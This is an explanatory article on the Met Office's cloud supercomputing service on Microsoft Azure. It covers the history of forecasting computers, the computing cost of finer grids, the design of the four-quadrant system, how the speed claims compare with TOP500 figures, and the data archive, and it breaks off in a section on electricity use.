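# The Met Office's cloud supercomputing service

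## What did the Met Office announce, and what do its words mean?

In November 2026 the Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service, announced that it had finished moving its supercomputing to the cloud. Microsoft owns and runs the machines, and Met Office staff use them remotely for daily forecasts and climate research. In *Met Office completes world-first cloud supercomputing transformation*, the Met Office (2026) said it had delivered "the world's first fully managed cloud supercomputing service for weather and climate science", and that the service was "now in operational use".

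The Met Office had used most of those words before. Lawrence (2021) promised a "fully managed service delivery model" in slides from May 2021. Forecasts have run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, since May 2025, and the Met Office's press office called that switch "another world first" in *Numerical Weather Prediction at 60*, an anniversary article. So the news in November 2026 was mostly the word "completes". By then, for instance, the Met Office's long-term archive of observations and model output (MASS) was also running on Azure, as the National Centre for Atmospheric Science (NCAS) told users that August in a notice, *New MASS archive now available* (2026). Even "completes" needs some care, because the Met Office has elsewhere said that the phased introduction of the new supercomputer ends in 2027. Whether the service is the first of its kind depends on how narrowly one reads "fully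 managed" and "cloud".

### Who depends on the forecasts

Vice-Admiral Robert FitzRoy founded the Met Office in 1854 to study the climate of the seas and make sailing safer. It started a storm-warning service in early 1861 and issued a public forecast that August, according to the Met Office's *Our history*. Today it is an executive agency of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has its own chief executive and board but is legally part of the department. It is also a trading fund, which means it earns its income from customers. Most of this income comes from other public bodies, which pay for particular services under agreements. One of the largest agreements covers the Public Weather Service, the forecasts and warnings that everyone in the country can use.

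The Met Office and the department list the Met Office's duties in a framework document (Met Office, 2025). The Met Office issues the national severe weather warnings. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, it must cooperate and share information with the other bodies that prepare for emergencies, and regulations made in 2005 require those bodies to take its warning arrangements into account. It is also responsible for four entries on the National Risk Register, the government's list of serious dangers to the country: storms, heatwaves, severe cold and snow, and severe space weather (bursts of radiation and particles from the Sun that can disrupt satellites and power grids).

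Much of the Met Office's work extends beyond the UK. It is one of only two World Area Forecast Centres under the international convention on civil aviation, and a separate treaty on safety at sea requires it to issue forecasts and warnings for shipping. The Ministry of Defence relies on it for operational and intelligence support. In its annual report, the Met Office (2025) describes itself as NATO's lead forecaster, on duty every hour of the year, and says it has more than 150 customers in the energy industry.

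All these users need the forecast on time. A forecast run is one complete pass of the computer model, from the latest observations to a finished prediction. The Met Office repeats it several times a day so that each forecast starts from newer observations. If a run fails, forecasters have to use the previous one, which is based on observations that are hours older. Few people would notice in calm weather, but when a storm is deepening fast, forecasters relying on the older run may warn the wrong counties. A corrected forecast is of little use if it arrives after the lorries have set out or the aircraft has taken off.

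The annual report gives an example of the benefit of timely warnings. During Storm Éowyn in January 2025, the RAC, a motoring organisation that rescues stranded drivers, reported a significant fall in breakdowns, which the Met Office takes as a sign that many drivers heeded the warnings. This is thin evidence, since people have other reasons to stay at home in a gale, but it illustrates that a forecast helps only if people receive it early enough to change their plans.

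In the Met Office's published account of the 2025 switch, chief executive Penny Endersby likened replacing the supercomputer to changing an aircraft's engines during a flight over the Atlantic, "because you can never have a stop".

### The hardware terms

A supercomputer consists of many processors joined by a fast network so that they can work on one calculation together. The network matters as much as the processors. Separate computers could sort a large set of photographs, because each photograph can be handled on its own, but the parts of a weather forecast depend on each other. The rain over Wales an hour from now depends on the air over the Irish Sea now, so the processors calculating the weather over Wales need constant updates from those calculating it over the sea.

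Charles Ewen, the Met Office's chief data and information officer, prefers to define supercomputing by what people typically use it for, which is scientific simulation. He gave this definition in Computer Weekly's *Met Office ‘supercomputing as a service’ one year old*, when discussing what makes the Azure system a supercomputer if it is "merely" computing delivered through the cloud. This test is looser than the one based on processors and networks, and a large collection of ordinary rented computers might pass it.

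A core is an independent calculating unit inside a processor chip. An ordinary laptop has about four to two dozen. The Azure system has about 1.8 million, according to the Met Office's *A year of cloud-powered weather forecasting*, and together they can do around 60 quadrillion calculations a second.

That speed is 60 petaflops, or 60 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second (a quadrillion is a one followed by fifteen zeros). If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum a second without stopping, they would need about twelve weeks to match what the system can do in one second. Sixty petaflops is the peak speed the hardware could reach under ideal conditions, and real programs run slower because cores spend part of their time waiting for data.

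The cores in the Azure system belong to CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in nearly every computer. GPUs are chips that do many simple operations at once. Engineers designed them to draw images on screens, and AI developers adopted them because training an AI model consists largely of simple operations repeated an enormous number of times. AI companies often quote far larger speeds for their GPU clusters than the Met Office's 60 petaflops, but those speeds are frequently for less precise arithmetic, so the figures are not directly comparable.

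### From borrowed machines to the Crays

The first computer forecasts in the UK ran on machines that the Met Office did not own. In 1952 Fred Bushby and Mavis Hinds used EDSAC, at Cambridge, and LEO, which the catering company Lyons had designed for its own business. *From LEO to Azure* (Selwood and Catlow, 2025) mentions evening sessions at Cadby Hall, the Lyons headquarters. According to the Met Office's *History of numerical weather prediction*, the grid had 12 by 8 points, 260 km apart, and a 24-hour forecast took four hours to compute. The Met Office installed its own first computer, a Ferranti Mercury nicknamed Meteor, at Dunstable in January 1959. Its successor, an English Electric KDF9 that cost £500,000, produced the first operational computer forecast on 2 November 1965. The KDF9 did 60,000 arithmetic operations a second, so the Azure system is a trillion times as fast. On 12 June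 1991 the Met Office introduced the Unified Model, a single physics-based model for both weather and climate. The spacing of its global forecast grid fell from about 90 km in 1991 to 10 km in 2017. When the Met Office moved from Bracknell to Exeter in 2003, it moved its supercomputers one at a time so that one could keep running while the other was moved, and it missed no forecasts. The last machines it ran for itself were three Cray XC40s, installed from 2015 and now replaced by Azure. They had 460,000 cores between them, and the Met Office has given their combined speed as 14 petaflops in one place and 16 in another, so the Azure system is roughly four times as fast.

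A weather service says a system is in "operational use" when it does the routine, scheduled work that customers rely on, as opposed to research or trials. The Mercury never reached that stage. The Met Office tried out a forecasting routine on it in early 1960, but the forecasts took too long to run, and staff concluded that they needed a faster and more reliable computer. They didn't produce forecasts that people could depend on until 1965.

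The Met Office used two identical Crays for time-critical forecasts and a third, larger one for research, development and collaboration, according to its *Our supercomputer for weather and climate forecasting*. Lawrence gives each of the identical machines 109,376 cores and 2.8 petaflops. That leaves about 240,000 cores for the research machine, slightly more than half the total. A national weather service's supercomputer is therefore as much for research as for forecasting, which is why the November 2026 claim covers weather and climate "science" as well as operational use.

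### Owning, renting and buying a managed service

In cloud computing, customers remotely use machines that a provider owns and runs. Usually many customers share the machines and pay for what they use. Supercomputing has mostly involved one institution buying one enormous machine for its own building. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting organisation, still treats the two as separate tools. *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Snell, 2026) describes their roles there as different but complementary. The Met Office has combined the two by having a cloud provider run a supercomputer for it, and "managed service" describes the terms of that arrangement.

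Suppose a school has to get its pupils in by nine every morning. It could buy a bus, but it would then need a driver, a garage and a mechanic, and would be responsible for repairs. It could hand out tickets for the public bus, which cost nothing on days when nobody travels, but the school can't set the timetable and the bus may be full. Or it could sign a multi-year contract with a coach company, which would reserve coaches for the school, employ the drivers, do the repairs and promise in writing to arrive on time.

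The Met Office owned its previous Cray supercomputers, 140 tonnes of equipment, and ran the data centres that housed them. Ordinary cloud computing, in which customers share machines, would suit a forecaster badly because a forecast needs a very large number of cores at once, at fixed hours of the day. Under the Azure service, Microsoft provides, houses, runs and repairs machines dedicated to weather and climate work. Selwood and Catlow note that the Met Office had never before run its operations outside its own data centre. They say the new arrangement, with four systems in two centres, gives higher resilience.

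Microsoft, which supplies the Met Office's dedicated supercomputer, also runs a public cloud. Ewen told Microsoft's interviewer in 2025 that the Met Office can add capacity for particular research projects case by case, without building anything. How useful this is in practice depends on the price and on how much capacity Microsoft has free at the time.

The Met Office contrasts this with what it calls "build and handover", in which a supplier delivers a machine and the customer takes over. It says that engineers from both organisations now work side by side on the platform and share accountability for the results. Endersby said more bluntly that running the supercomputer "is now a job for specialists" and that the Met Office's own job is to help people make better decisions. That division of labour is sensible, but it is notable for an organisation that had run its own computers since 1959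 and had as good a claim as anyone to be a specialist.

"Fully managed" applies only to the computing. The Met Office still decides which models to run and is still responsible for the forecasts they produce. Its legal duties to warn the public and shipping did not pass to Microsoft.

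## Why does weather forecasting need a supercomputer?

In 1917 Lewis Fry Richardson, a mathematician, worked out a six-hour weather forecast by hand. It took six weeks and was wrong, as Selwood and Catlow recall, but forecasters still use his approach. They estimate the present state of the atmosphere, use the equations of physics to calculate its state a few minutes later, and repeat the calculation until they reach the time they want to forecast. They need a supercomputer because they have to do an enormous number of calculations in little time.

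### One cycle, from observations to output

Each cycle starts with observations, mostly from satellites but also from weather stations, balloons, ships, buoys, radar and aircraft. Most satellite instruments measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be inferred. After quality checks, tens of millions of observations enter the global model every six hours and tens of thousands enter the regional models every hour, according to the Met Office's *Observations*. The Met Office also says it gathers more than 50 billion observations a day. If both figures count the same thing, fewer than one in a hundred reach the global model.

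Even tens of millions of observations leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured, so the Met Office fills the gaps with its own previous forecast. Combining the observations with that forecast is called data assimilation. The Met Office calls the previous forecast the "background" and the corrected state the "analysis", and it gives more weight to whichever source it trusts more. Suppose the background puts the temperature at 10°C and is typically wrong by 1 degree, while a thermometer reads 12°C and is typically wrong by 2 degrees. (Even an excellent thermometer can be this far off, because it measures one spot and the model needs an average for a whole grid square.) The standard statistical method weights each value by one over the square of its typical error, so the background counts four times as much as the thermometer and the analysis is 10.4°C.

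The real system does this for every variable at once. It includes statistics on how errors in different variables are correlated, so a single pressure reading can also correct the estimated wind nearby. The global system compares each observation with the model at the time it was taken. This means running a simplified model over several hours repeatedly, with slightly different starting conditions each time, until it fits the observations well. Assimilation is therefore a large computing job in its own right.

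The main forecast then runs forward from the analysis. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a small error in the analysis can grow into a large one within days, so the Met Office also runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If the forecasts stay close together, forecasters can be fairly confident. The Met Office runs 18 global ensemble forecasts every six hours and pools the latest two sets to make 36. For the UK, it runs three an hour and pools the last six hours' forecasts to make 18.

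The settings below date from an upgrade in January 2026 and come from the Met Office's *Numerical weather prediction models*. All four models have 70 levels.

| Model | Grid spacing | Columns | Time step | Length of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 10 km | 4.9 million | 4 minutes | 6 days twice a day, 2½ days twice a day |
| Global ensemble | 20 km | 1.2 million | 5 minutes | 10 days |
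| UK | 1.5 km, widening to 4 km at the edges | 970,000 | 1 minute | 5 days twice a day, shorter at other hours |
| UK ensemble | 2.2 km, widening to 4 km at the edges | 560,000 | 100 seconds | 5 days |

The Met Office has to produce its forecasts quickly. Output from the midnight UK run normally reaches customers between 01:40 and 02:10, from the global run between 04:30 and 04:50, and from the global ensemble by 06:55, according to the Met Office's *Atmospheric model run availability*. The global model can run for only about an hour of that time. *Met Office HPC Update* (Selwood, 2018) gave the limit as 60 minutes, and *Design Aspects of the Met Office Dynamical Core* (Bendall, 2025) still used a one-hour window. The Met Office spends the rest of the time waiting for late observations, assimilating them and processing the output.

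### Counting the cells

The Met Office's grid has 2,560 points around each circle of latitude and 1,920 from pole to pole. That makes 4.9 million columns, close to the 5.1 million needed to cover the Earth in 10 km squares. Each column has 70 levels, for a total of 344 million cells. A six-day forecast in four-minute steps takes 2,160 steps, so the computer has to perform about 740 billion cell updates, each covering wind, temperature, pressure, moisture and other variables.

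According to Selwood's figures, the global run took 44 minutes in 2018 on about 18,000 cores of the old Cray machines. A laptop with eight equally fast cores wouldn't have enough memory for the run, and even with enough memory it would need about ten weeks.

But 18,000 cores is only 1% of the 1.8 million in the Azure system. The share looks much the same for LFRic, the new atmospheric software that will replace the Unified Model. In *Performance and scaling of the LFRic weather and climate model*, Bull, Coughtrie and colleagues (2024) expected LFRic's first operational 10 km forecast to run on 147 nodes, the individual computers that make up a supercomputer. Each of their nodes had 128 cores, for a total of 18,816. Running one global forecast therefore takes a supercomputer, but one far smaller than the Met Office's.

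The ensemble accounts for some of the rest. Each member has a quarter as many columns as the main forecast, but there are 18 members and they run for ten days. Measured by cells and time steps, one set of ensemble forecasts takes six times as much computation as the six-day main forecast. Research and climate work take a great deal more, and by 2018 climate work alone was using about half the Crays' time.

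### What a finer grid costs

Halving the grid spacing turns each square into four, which quadruples the number of columns. The time step also has to shrink. A jet-stream wind of 50 metres a second travels 12 km in four minutes, or 1.2 cells on a 10 km grid. On a 5 km grid it would cross 2.4 cells in the same step. If air passes through too many cells in one step, the calculation loses track of what happened on the way, and it can become inaccurate or break down altogether. Modellers watch a ratio called the Courant number:

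Courant number = wind speed × time step ÷ grid spacing

Keeping the ratio of time step to grid spacing constant means halving the time step whenever the spacing halves. Halving the spacing therefore takes eight times the work, because there are four times as many columns and twice as many steps. If the number of levels doubles too, it takes 16 times the work.

Geoffroy and Saint-Martin (2025), in *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2*, ran a French global model at grid spacings from 25 km down to 1.3 km and found that the computing needed rose roughly with the cube of the horizontal resolution. Going from 2.6 km to 1.3 km multiplied the computing needed for each simulated day by about 9.4. They kept 72 vertical levels throughout for practical reasons, although they note that horizontal and vertical resolution should ideally change together. Charles Ewen gave a similar rule of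 thumb in Computing's *Met Office CIO Charles Ewen*, a profile from when the Met Office used Cray supercomputers. He said that doubling the resolution takes eight times the computing in theory and about ten times in practice, because of overheads.

The Met Office's own models don't follow the rule exactly. Its 20 km model takes five-minute steps and its 10 km model takes four-minute steps, so the finer model needs about five times as much computing per simulated day. Between the two UK models, however, the time step shrinks by a larger proportion than the grid spacing. For planning, an eightfold increase in computing for each halving of the grid spacing is a reasonable average.

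### What the purchase could buy

The first phase of the new supercomputer was to raise computing capacity sixfold, with at least a further threefold increase in years six to ten, according to the Met Office's *Up to £1.2billion for weather and climate supercomputer* (2020). Together, these would raise capacity at least eighteenfold. If the whole sixfold gain went into horizontal detail, the global grid spacing would shrink by a factor of about 1.8, the cube root of six, from 10 km to 5.5 km. An eighteenfold gain would shrink it by a factor of 2.6, to 3.8 km. If the number of vertical levels rose in proportion, the spacing would be 6.4 km after the sixfold gain and 4.9 km after the eighteenfold gain.

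The sixfold figure may also be too high, since the Azure system's peak speed is only about four times that of the Crays. A fourfold increase would reduce the global grid spacing to a little over 6 km. The Met Office may have meant throughput on its own programs, which can improve by more than peak speed does.

None of these grids would let the global model simulate individual thunderstorms properly. A storm is typically a few kilometres across, and Geoffroy and Saint-Martin cite research showing that the smallest feature a model really captures is four to ten times its grid spacing, or at least 15 km on a 3.8 km grid. The global model would have to estimate the combined effect of smaller storms with approximate formulas, so finer detail over the UK will still depend on a separate regional model.

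Finer detail therefore takes a lot of new computing capacity, which could instead be used to run more ensemble members. The computing they need rises only in proportion to their number, so a sixfold gain in capacity could turn the 36 pooled global forecasts into 216. If a damaging storm had a true chance of 1 in 50, and the forecasts were independent and realistic, a set of 36 would miss it completely about half the time, while a set of 216 would miss it about once in 80 times. For an organisation that issues warnings, that improvement could be more useful than finer detail.

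The computing needed for a forecast also grows only in proportion to its length. The January 2026 upgrade extended the global ensemble from seven days to ten, which adds 43% to the computing needed for each run. According to the Met Office's account of the 2025 switch, Ewen's aim is a 14-day forecast about as accurate as a seven- to nine-day forecast was then. Achieving that accuracy is harder than running the model for longer, because the model's errors keep growing as the forecast extends.

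More detailed physics increases the computation needed for each cell. The same upgrade gave the UK models a new cloud scheme that tracks the number of droplets and ice particles as well as their mass, according to the Met Office's *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview*. Simulating the ocean also adds computation. Both global models exchange information during the run with an ocean model that has a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree, about 28 km at the equator.

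Climate research could use almost any amount of computing. According to NCAS's *Performance of Standard UM Configurations*, a climate run on the same 10 km global grid in 2021 simulated about a quarter of a year per day on ARCHER2, the national research supercomputer in Edinburgh, and each simulated year took 1.2 million core-hours (a core-hour is one core working for one hour). At that rate, simulating a century would take 400 days and use as many core-hours as the whole Azure system provides in nearly three days. Scientists want many such runs because each shows only one of the climates that could have occurred.

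The Met Office's four models still have the same grid spacings and 70 levels as in Selwood's slides from 2018. The Met Office says it put stability first in its first year on Azure and expects finer resolution in the coming years. The January 2026 upgrade focused mainly on physics, observations and longer forecasts.

### Traffic between the processors

The software shares out a forecast by cutting the globe into patches and giving each to a different group of cores. The planned LFRic run has 4.8 million columns on 18,816 cores. If every core had its own patch, each would hold 256 columns in a 16 by 16 square. To calculate the columns at the edge, a core needs current values from the 68 columns just outside, which belong to its neighbours. Programmers call this border a halo, and copying the latest values into it is a halo exchange. *LFRic* (2018), a paper on the software's design, explains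 how the program marks a halo as "dirty" when its values are out of date, so that it fetches new ones only when necessary.

Adding processors makes this problem worse. With four times as many cores, each patch would shrink to 8 by 8, or 64 columns, with a halo of 36. The halo would go from about a quarter of the patch's size to more than half, so each core would do much less calculation for every value it fetched.

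A second kind of traffic involves every processor at once. Sound crosses a 10 km cell in about 30 seconds, so a simple method that followed sound waves from cell to cell would need steps far shorter than four minutes. The Met Office's models avoid this by solving for the fastest waves across the whole globe together. The solver improves its answer in repeated passes, and the processors have to add up numbers from every patch along the way. These global sums contain very little data, but no processor can continue until the slowest contribution arrives. Halo exchanges depend mostly on how much data the network can carry, and global sums on how quickly it can deliver a short message, according to teaching slides from the Met Office (2020).

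Bull and colleagues tested the part of LFRic that calculates air movement. They increased the grid size and the number of nodes together, keeping 256 columns per core. On ARCHER2, the calculation time stayed constant and the halo exchanges took slightly longer. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the global sums. The program still ran acceptably on up to 98,304 cores, but the global sums were the main limit on scaling further.

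A formula called Amdahl's law shows how severe such limits can be. If a fraction P of a job can be split among n processors and the rest can't, then:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − P) + P ÷ n)

If 99.9% of a job's work can be split between cores, the job can never run more than 1,000 times as fast as on one core, even on a machine with 1.8 million cores.

When the Met Office was preparing to introduce the 10 km global model on its old Crays, early tests suggested a run of 55 minutes, inside the 60-minute limit, but some later trial runs took as long as 74 minutes. Selwood's team suspected that other jobs were crowding the internal network. The forecast's 518 nodes were scattered over seven sections of the machine, so the team packed them closer together and kept other work away from them. The run time fell to about 52 minutes, with no extra processors. Cray later designed a network called Slingshot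 partly to protect each job from other jobs' traffic, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Slingshot Interconnect* (2020).

The present global grid also adds to the data traffic between processors. Its lines of longitude meet at the poles, where neighbouring points are only 12 metres apart, as Bendall notes. A 50-metre-a-second wind there would cross 1,000 cells in one four-minute step, so the processors near the poles have to fetch data from far beyond their immediate neighbours. LFRic uses a grid based on a cube stretched into a sphere, which spaces the points much more evenly.

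### Does it matter how far away the machine is?

The Met Office moved these calculations to the cloud a few years after Computing's profile of Ewen reported that calculations this closely connected don't lend themselves to it. That is a good objection to ordinary cloud computing, where a customer's processors may be some distance apart and share a network with other customers. It is much weaker when the cloud provider has built a supercomputer with its own fast internal network. A forecast that needs about 1% of the cores can run inside one of the four Azure systems, so its halo exchanges and global sums can stay in one building.

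The connection to the Met Office's headquarters in Exeter carries instructions and data in and results out, and the processors don't wait for it at every time step. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a message to anywhere in southern England and back takes a few milliseconds. That delay makes no difference if it happens once per forecast. But a three-millisecond delay on, say, 100 exchanges in each of 2,160 steps would add 11 minutes to a run that has to finish within an hour.

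The Met Office and Microsoft told Computer Weekly that the delay is similar to the delay between the headquarters and the previous supercomputers. They gave no figures, but the claim is plausible, and even a delay several times longer would hardly affect the forecast.

The volume of data is a bigger problem. Ewen has estimated that operational forecasting involves 200 to 300 terabytes of data a day. Sending 300 terabytes to Exeter every day would require a constant 28 gigabits a second, hundreds of times the speed of a typical home broadband line. Most of that data can stay where it is because the long-term archive is now on Azure too.

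## How is the system built, and in what sense is it a cloud?

The service has three main parts: four supercomputers that run the forecasts and climate models, a separate cluster for jobs that move a lot of data but do little arithmetic, and an archive that stores the results. Microsoft and the Met Office described this design in some detail in 2021. They have published less about the machines that took over in 2025, so the 2021 plan is still the best guide to several parts of the system.

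### Four supercomputers in two buildings

Microsoft vice president Gayle Sheppard announced in 2021 that the supercomputer would have four "quadrants", each a Cray EX from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which had bought Cray. The supercomputing news site HPCwire reported that two would go in each of two UK data centres. Selwood and Catlow confirm that the Met Office now uses four systems in two centres, which are at undisclosed locations in southern England, according to the Science Museum's *Rain in five minutes*.

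Richard Lawrence, the Met Office's supercomputing specialist, said in 2021 that having four systems makes it easier to install software updates and to move work when one develops a fault. If Microsoft divided the cores equally, each quadrant has about 450,000 cores and a peak speed of 15 petaflops, roughly the combined peak speed of the three old Crays. The main global forecast would need about 4% of one quadrant. If a fire or power cut closed a data centre, the Met Office would still have about twice its old peak speed.

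| Detail | 2021 plan | Running system |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Four HPE Cray EX machines, two per data centre | Four systems in two data centres |
| Processors | AMD "Milan" CPUs, with newer AMD chips to follow | CPUs, probably Milan |
| Cores | More than 1.5 million | About 1.8 million |
| Peak speed | More than 60 petaflops | About 60 petaflops |
| Cluster for data-heavy jobs | Azure HB-series | Not confirmed |
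| Archive | In Azure, with about 1.5 exabytes by 2027 | In Azure, current size not confirmed |

The evidence on the processors comes from Monsoon3, a research service that the Met Office shares with the Natural Environment Research Council. Each of its 130 nodes has two Milan chips and 256 gigabytes of memory, according to NCAS's *Monsoon3*. Each chip is made of eight smaller pieces of silicon with eight cores each, so a node has 128 cores. But NCAS describes Monsoon3 as "hosted at the Met Office in Exeter", so it may be separate from the Azure machines. If the Azure nodes are the same, 1.8 million cores would require about 14,000 nodes.

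### The second cluster and the path of a forecast

Lawrence (2021), in *Met Office HPC and Cloud Convergence*, called the second part of the system "I/O focused HPC", meaning high-performance computing for jobs dominated by input and output. For example, finding the strongest gust at every point in the UK over 30 years of simulated weather requires the computer to read an enormous number of values and make one simple comparison for each, so it spends most of its time waiting for storage. On a Cray, this job would tie up processors and a very fast network that it hardly used.

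Lawrence's plan put these jobs on Azure's HB-series, a type of cluster that Microsoft also rents to other customers. One version has 120 AMD cores and 480 gigabytes of memory per node, according to *PTM-Psi on the Cloud* (2025), a study that ran protein simulations on it. That is nearly twice the memory of a Monsoon3 node. The nodes communicate over InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, so the cluster could run some simulations too.

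In this design, observations go to one of the Crays, which assimilates them and runs the model. To save results without holding up the calculation, LFRic passes them to a separate program, XIOS, which writes the files, as Bull and colleagues explain. The data cluster can then turn the raw output into maps and statistics. All four Crays share one archive, so researchers can retrieve old results whichever Cray produced them.

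Lawrence's plan made Microsoft responsible for both the computers and their connections to Exeter. The Science Museum says the Met Office reaches the machines "via the internet", which doesn't make clear whether the traffic uses public routes or a private line.

### Do the core and speed figures fit together?

Dividing 60 petaflops by 1.8 million cores gives about 33 billion operations a second for each core. In theory, this equals the chip's clock speed (the number of cycles it completes each second) multiplied by the number of operations a core can do per cycle.

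TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, provides a way to check. Its June 2025 edition included a Cray EX with 327,680 AMD cores, a clock speed of 2.25 billion cycles a second (2.25 GHz) and a peak of 11.80 petaflops, or 36 billion operations a second per core. That is 16 operations per cycle. Its chips are one generation older than Milan, but Milan cores also do 16 operations per cycle, so the Met Office's cores would need to run at about 2.1 GHz to reach 33 billion a second.

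That speed is plausible because AMD's standard 64-core Milan chips have base speeds of 2.0 to 2.45 GHz, which would give 1.8 million cores a combined peak of 58 to 71 petaflops.

The 2021 figures fit a faster chip, since reaching 60 petaflops with 1.5 million cores takes a clock speed of 2.5 GHz, at or just above the top of that range. The number of cores has since risen by a fifth, but the published speed is still 60 petaflops. Either Microsoft installed slower chips than it first intended, or 60 is an old round number and the true peak is closer to 70. Some of the extra cores may also be the newer AMD chips that Sheppard said would follow.

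### Is it one of the world's top five CPU clusters?

Ewen told Computer Weekly in 2026 that the system is "certainly in the top five" of the world's CPU clusters, but it is far slower than the top five supercomputers of all kinds. LineShine, in Shenzhen, leads the November 2026 TOP500 list with 2,198 petaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER Booster come next, and all five exceed 1,000 petaflops, as the Russian publisher Open Systems reported in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). These are measured speeds on Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a huge set of equations, whereas the Met Office's 60 petaflops is a theoretical peak. Operators decide whether to submit a result, and it is unconfirmed whether the Met Office's machines are on the list.

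The Met Office's system compares much better when only CPUs are counted, because this excludes El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER Booster, which get most of their speed from GPUs. Japan's Fugaku stays in the comparison because it uses only CPUs. It has 158,976 processors, each with a peak of 3.072 trillion operations a second, according to *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy* (2025). Its total peak is therefore 488 petaflops, eight times the Met Office's total.

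Ewen's claim also depends on counting the four quadrants as one cluster. Together they have about twice the peak speed of ARCHER2, the CPU-based national research supercomputer. ARCHER2 had an estimated peak of 28 petaflops, according to NCAS's *ARCHER2*. Each quadrant has about half of ARCHER2's speed, so no single quadrant was the fastest CPU machine even in the UK when Ewen made the claim.

The Cray EX with a peak of 11.80 petaflops scored 10.01 petaflops on Linpack and ranked 143rd in the June 2025 TOP500 list. At the same efficiency, a single quadrant would score about 13 petaflops and rank somewhat higher. In 2021, the supercomputer was expected to rank among the world's top 25, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to help Met Office build world's most advanced climate forecasting supercomputer*.

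The four systems combined could plausibly rank among the top five CPU clusters. But the Met Office can't sensibly split one large calculation between data centres, so the relevant size for such a calculation is that of one quadrant.

### Why six times the capacity doesn't mean six times the petaflops

News reports on the 2025 launch gave different figures for the improvement. Digital Watch's *Met Office and Microsoft debut AI-ready forecasting system* described the new system as more than four times faster than the old one, a comparison of peak speeds. The Science Museum called it about six times more powerful. That figure matches the increase the Met Office asked for in its contract, which it did not define by peak speed.

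According to HPCwire, Lawrence said in 2021 that the Met Office measures capacity "not through petaflops", a unit of computing speed, "but through our weather forecast workloads". The Met Office gave bidders test programs based on its own forecasting and asked for six times the volume of completed work.

This is a sensible way to buy a weather computer, because weather models run far below a machine's peak speed. A second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), illustrates the gap. It solves equations in repeated passes, somewhat like the global solver in a weather model, and does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. LineShine reaches 22 petaflops on HPCG, 1% of its Linpack speed, and Fugaku reaches 16, or 3.3% of its peak. LineShine is at least four times as fast as Fugaku by headline speed, but less than 1.4 times as fast on HPCG.

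The Met Office's new system has 3.9 times as many cores as the old one, with about the same peak speed per core. To do six times the forecasting work, each new core has to do about 1.5 times as much as an old one. Fuller use of the machines could explain only part of this, since the old Crays were already at least 80% to 90% busy. The rest would have to come from chips that waste fewer cycles and a network that delays them less.

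A test that Carpenter described in a talk for HPE gives some evidence of the network's contribution. It ran the Unified Model on a Cray XC40 and a Cray EX alongside a program designed to flood the network with messages. The congestion was obvious on the XC40, the type of machine the Met Office used to own, but didn't affect the EX. HPE sells the EX and so had a strong incentive to choose a flattering test, but the result is consistent with the trouble that traffic from other jobs caused on the Met Office's old machines.

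The Met Office also says in its annual report that the first generation of hardware will bring a sixfold increase. Neither Lawrence's remarks nor the launch reports include timings that would show whether it has, so the figure remains a contract target that outsiders can't check.

### The archive

Until 2026 the Met Office kept its long-term data on magnetic tape, in Oracle tape libraries controlled by IBM software. A contract notice, *MASS HPSS Support* (2025), describes this system, MASS, as the Met Office's "sole long-term archive" for forecasting and research data. Tape is cheap and lasts well, but it is slow to read because a machine has to find the right cartridge, load it and wind the tape to the right place.

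Lawrence planned an "active archive" in Azure, with fast storage, that users could search as well as retrieve data from. Researchers would keep the commands they already used, so their existing programs wouldn't all need rewriting. The running system mostly follows this plan. *New MOOSE and MASS*, a guide from JASMIN, a data-analysis service for environmental scientists, says users still work through a command-line tool called MOOSE, although some less common options are gone. They now have one account instead of several, with the same access to data from every system, and they log in by typing a code into a web browser. Users on JASMIN can read the archive but not add to it.

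JASMIN's guide still calls MASS a "tape archive". The wording may be out of date, or Microsoft may keep rarely used data on tape behind the new system. If it does, some requests could be as slow as before.

The archive started with more than 220 petabytes of old data, which had to be moved from tape into Azure, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tape Ark to transfer Met Office data*. A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. Lawrence expected the total to reach about 1.5 exabytes by 2027 and 4 exabytes by 2032. An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, or roughly the storage of a million one-terabyte laptops.

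These totals were based on a forecast of how much data the models would produce. In 2021 they produced about 200 terabytes a day. The Met Office expected Generation 1 to increase this fivefold, to a petabyte a day, and Generation 2 to increase it to 2.5 petabytes. Simon McLellan, its head of data engagement, has since said in *How the Met Office utilises Big Data in its operations* that its systems handle "around a petabyte of data every single day". That matches the prediction for Generation 1, but "handle" could include observations coming in and data going out to customers. Ewen's estimate of 200 to 300 terabytes covered only operational forecasting.

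The plan doesn't leave room to keep everything the models produce. Growing the archive from 1.5 to 4 exabytes in five years means adding about 1.4 petabytes a day. At the predicted Generation 2 rate of 2.5 petabytes a day, the models would fill the added space in less than three years. The Met Office must have expected the new hardware to arrive late in the period or planned to discard much of the output. Even so, its archive would grow nearly three times as fast as ECMWF's, which adds about 480 terabytes a day according to *The living archive*.

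Endersby told Carbon Brief that the supercomputer needs to be in the cloud because the Met Office now has so much data. Moving 1.5 exabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take almost four years, so anyone who wants to analyse much of the data has to do it where the data is stored. This is a strong reason to keep the archive and the computers together, but the Met Office could have done that on its own site, as it did with the tape libraries. The cloud's advantage is clearer for outside users, because Azure can offer them computing next to the archive without giving them time on the supercomputers.

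### Electricity and cooling

The three old Crays drew between 5.2 and 5.5 megawatts, according to Lawrence's *Met Office HPC* (2021). That comes to about 47 gigawatt-hours a year. Lawrence listed the difficulty of getting enough power to the Exeter site among the reasons for a new approach.

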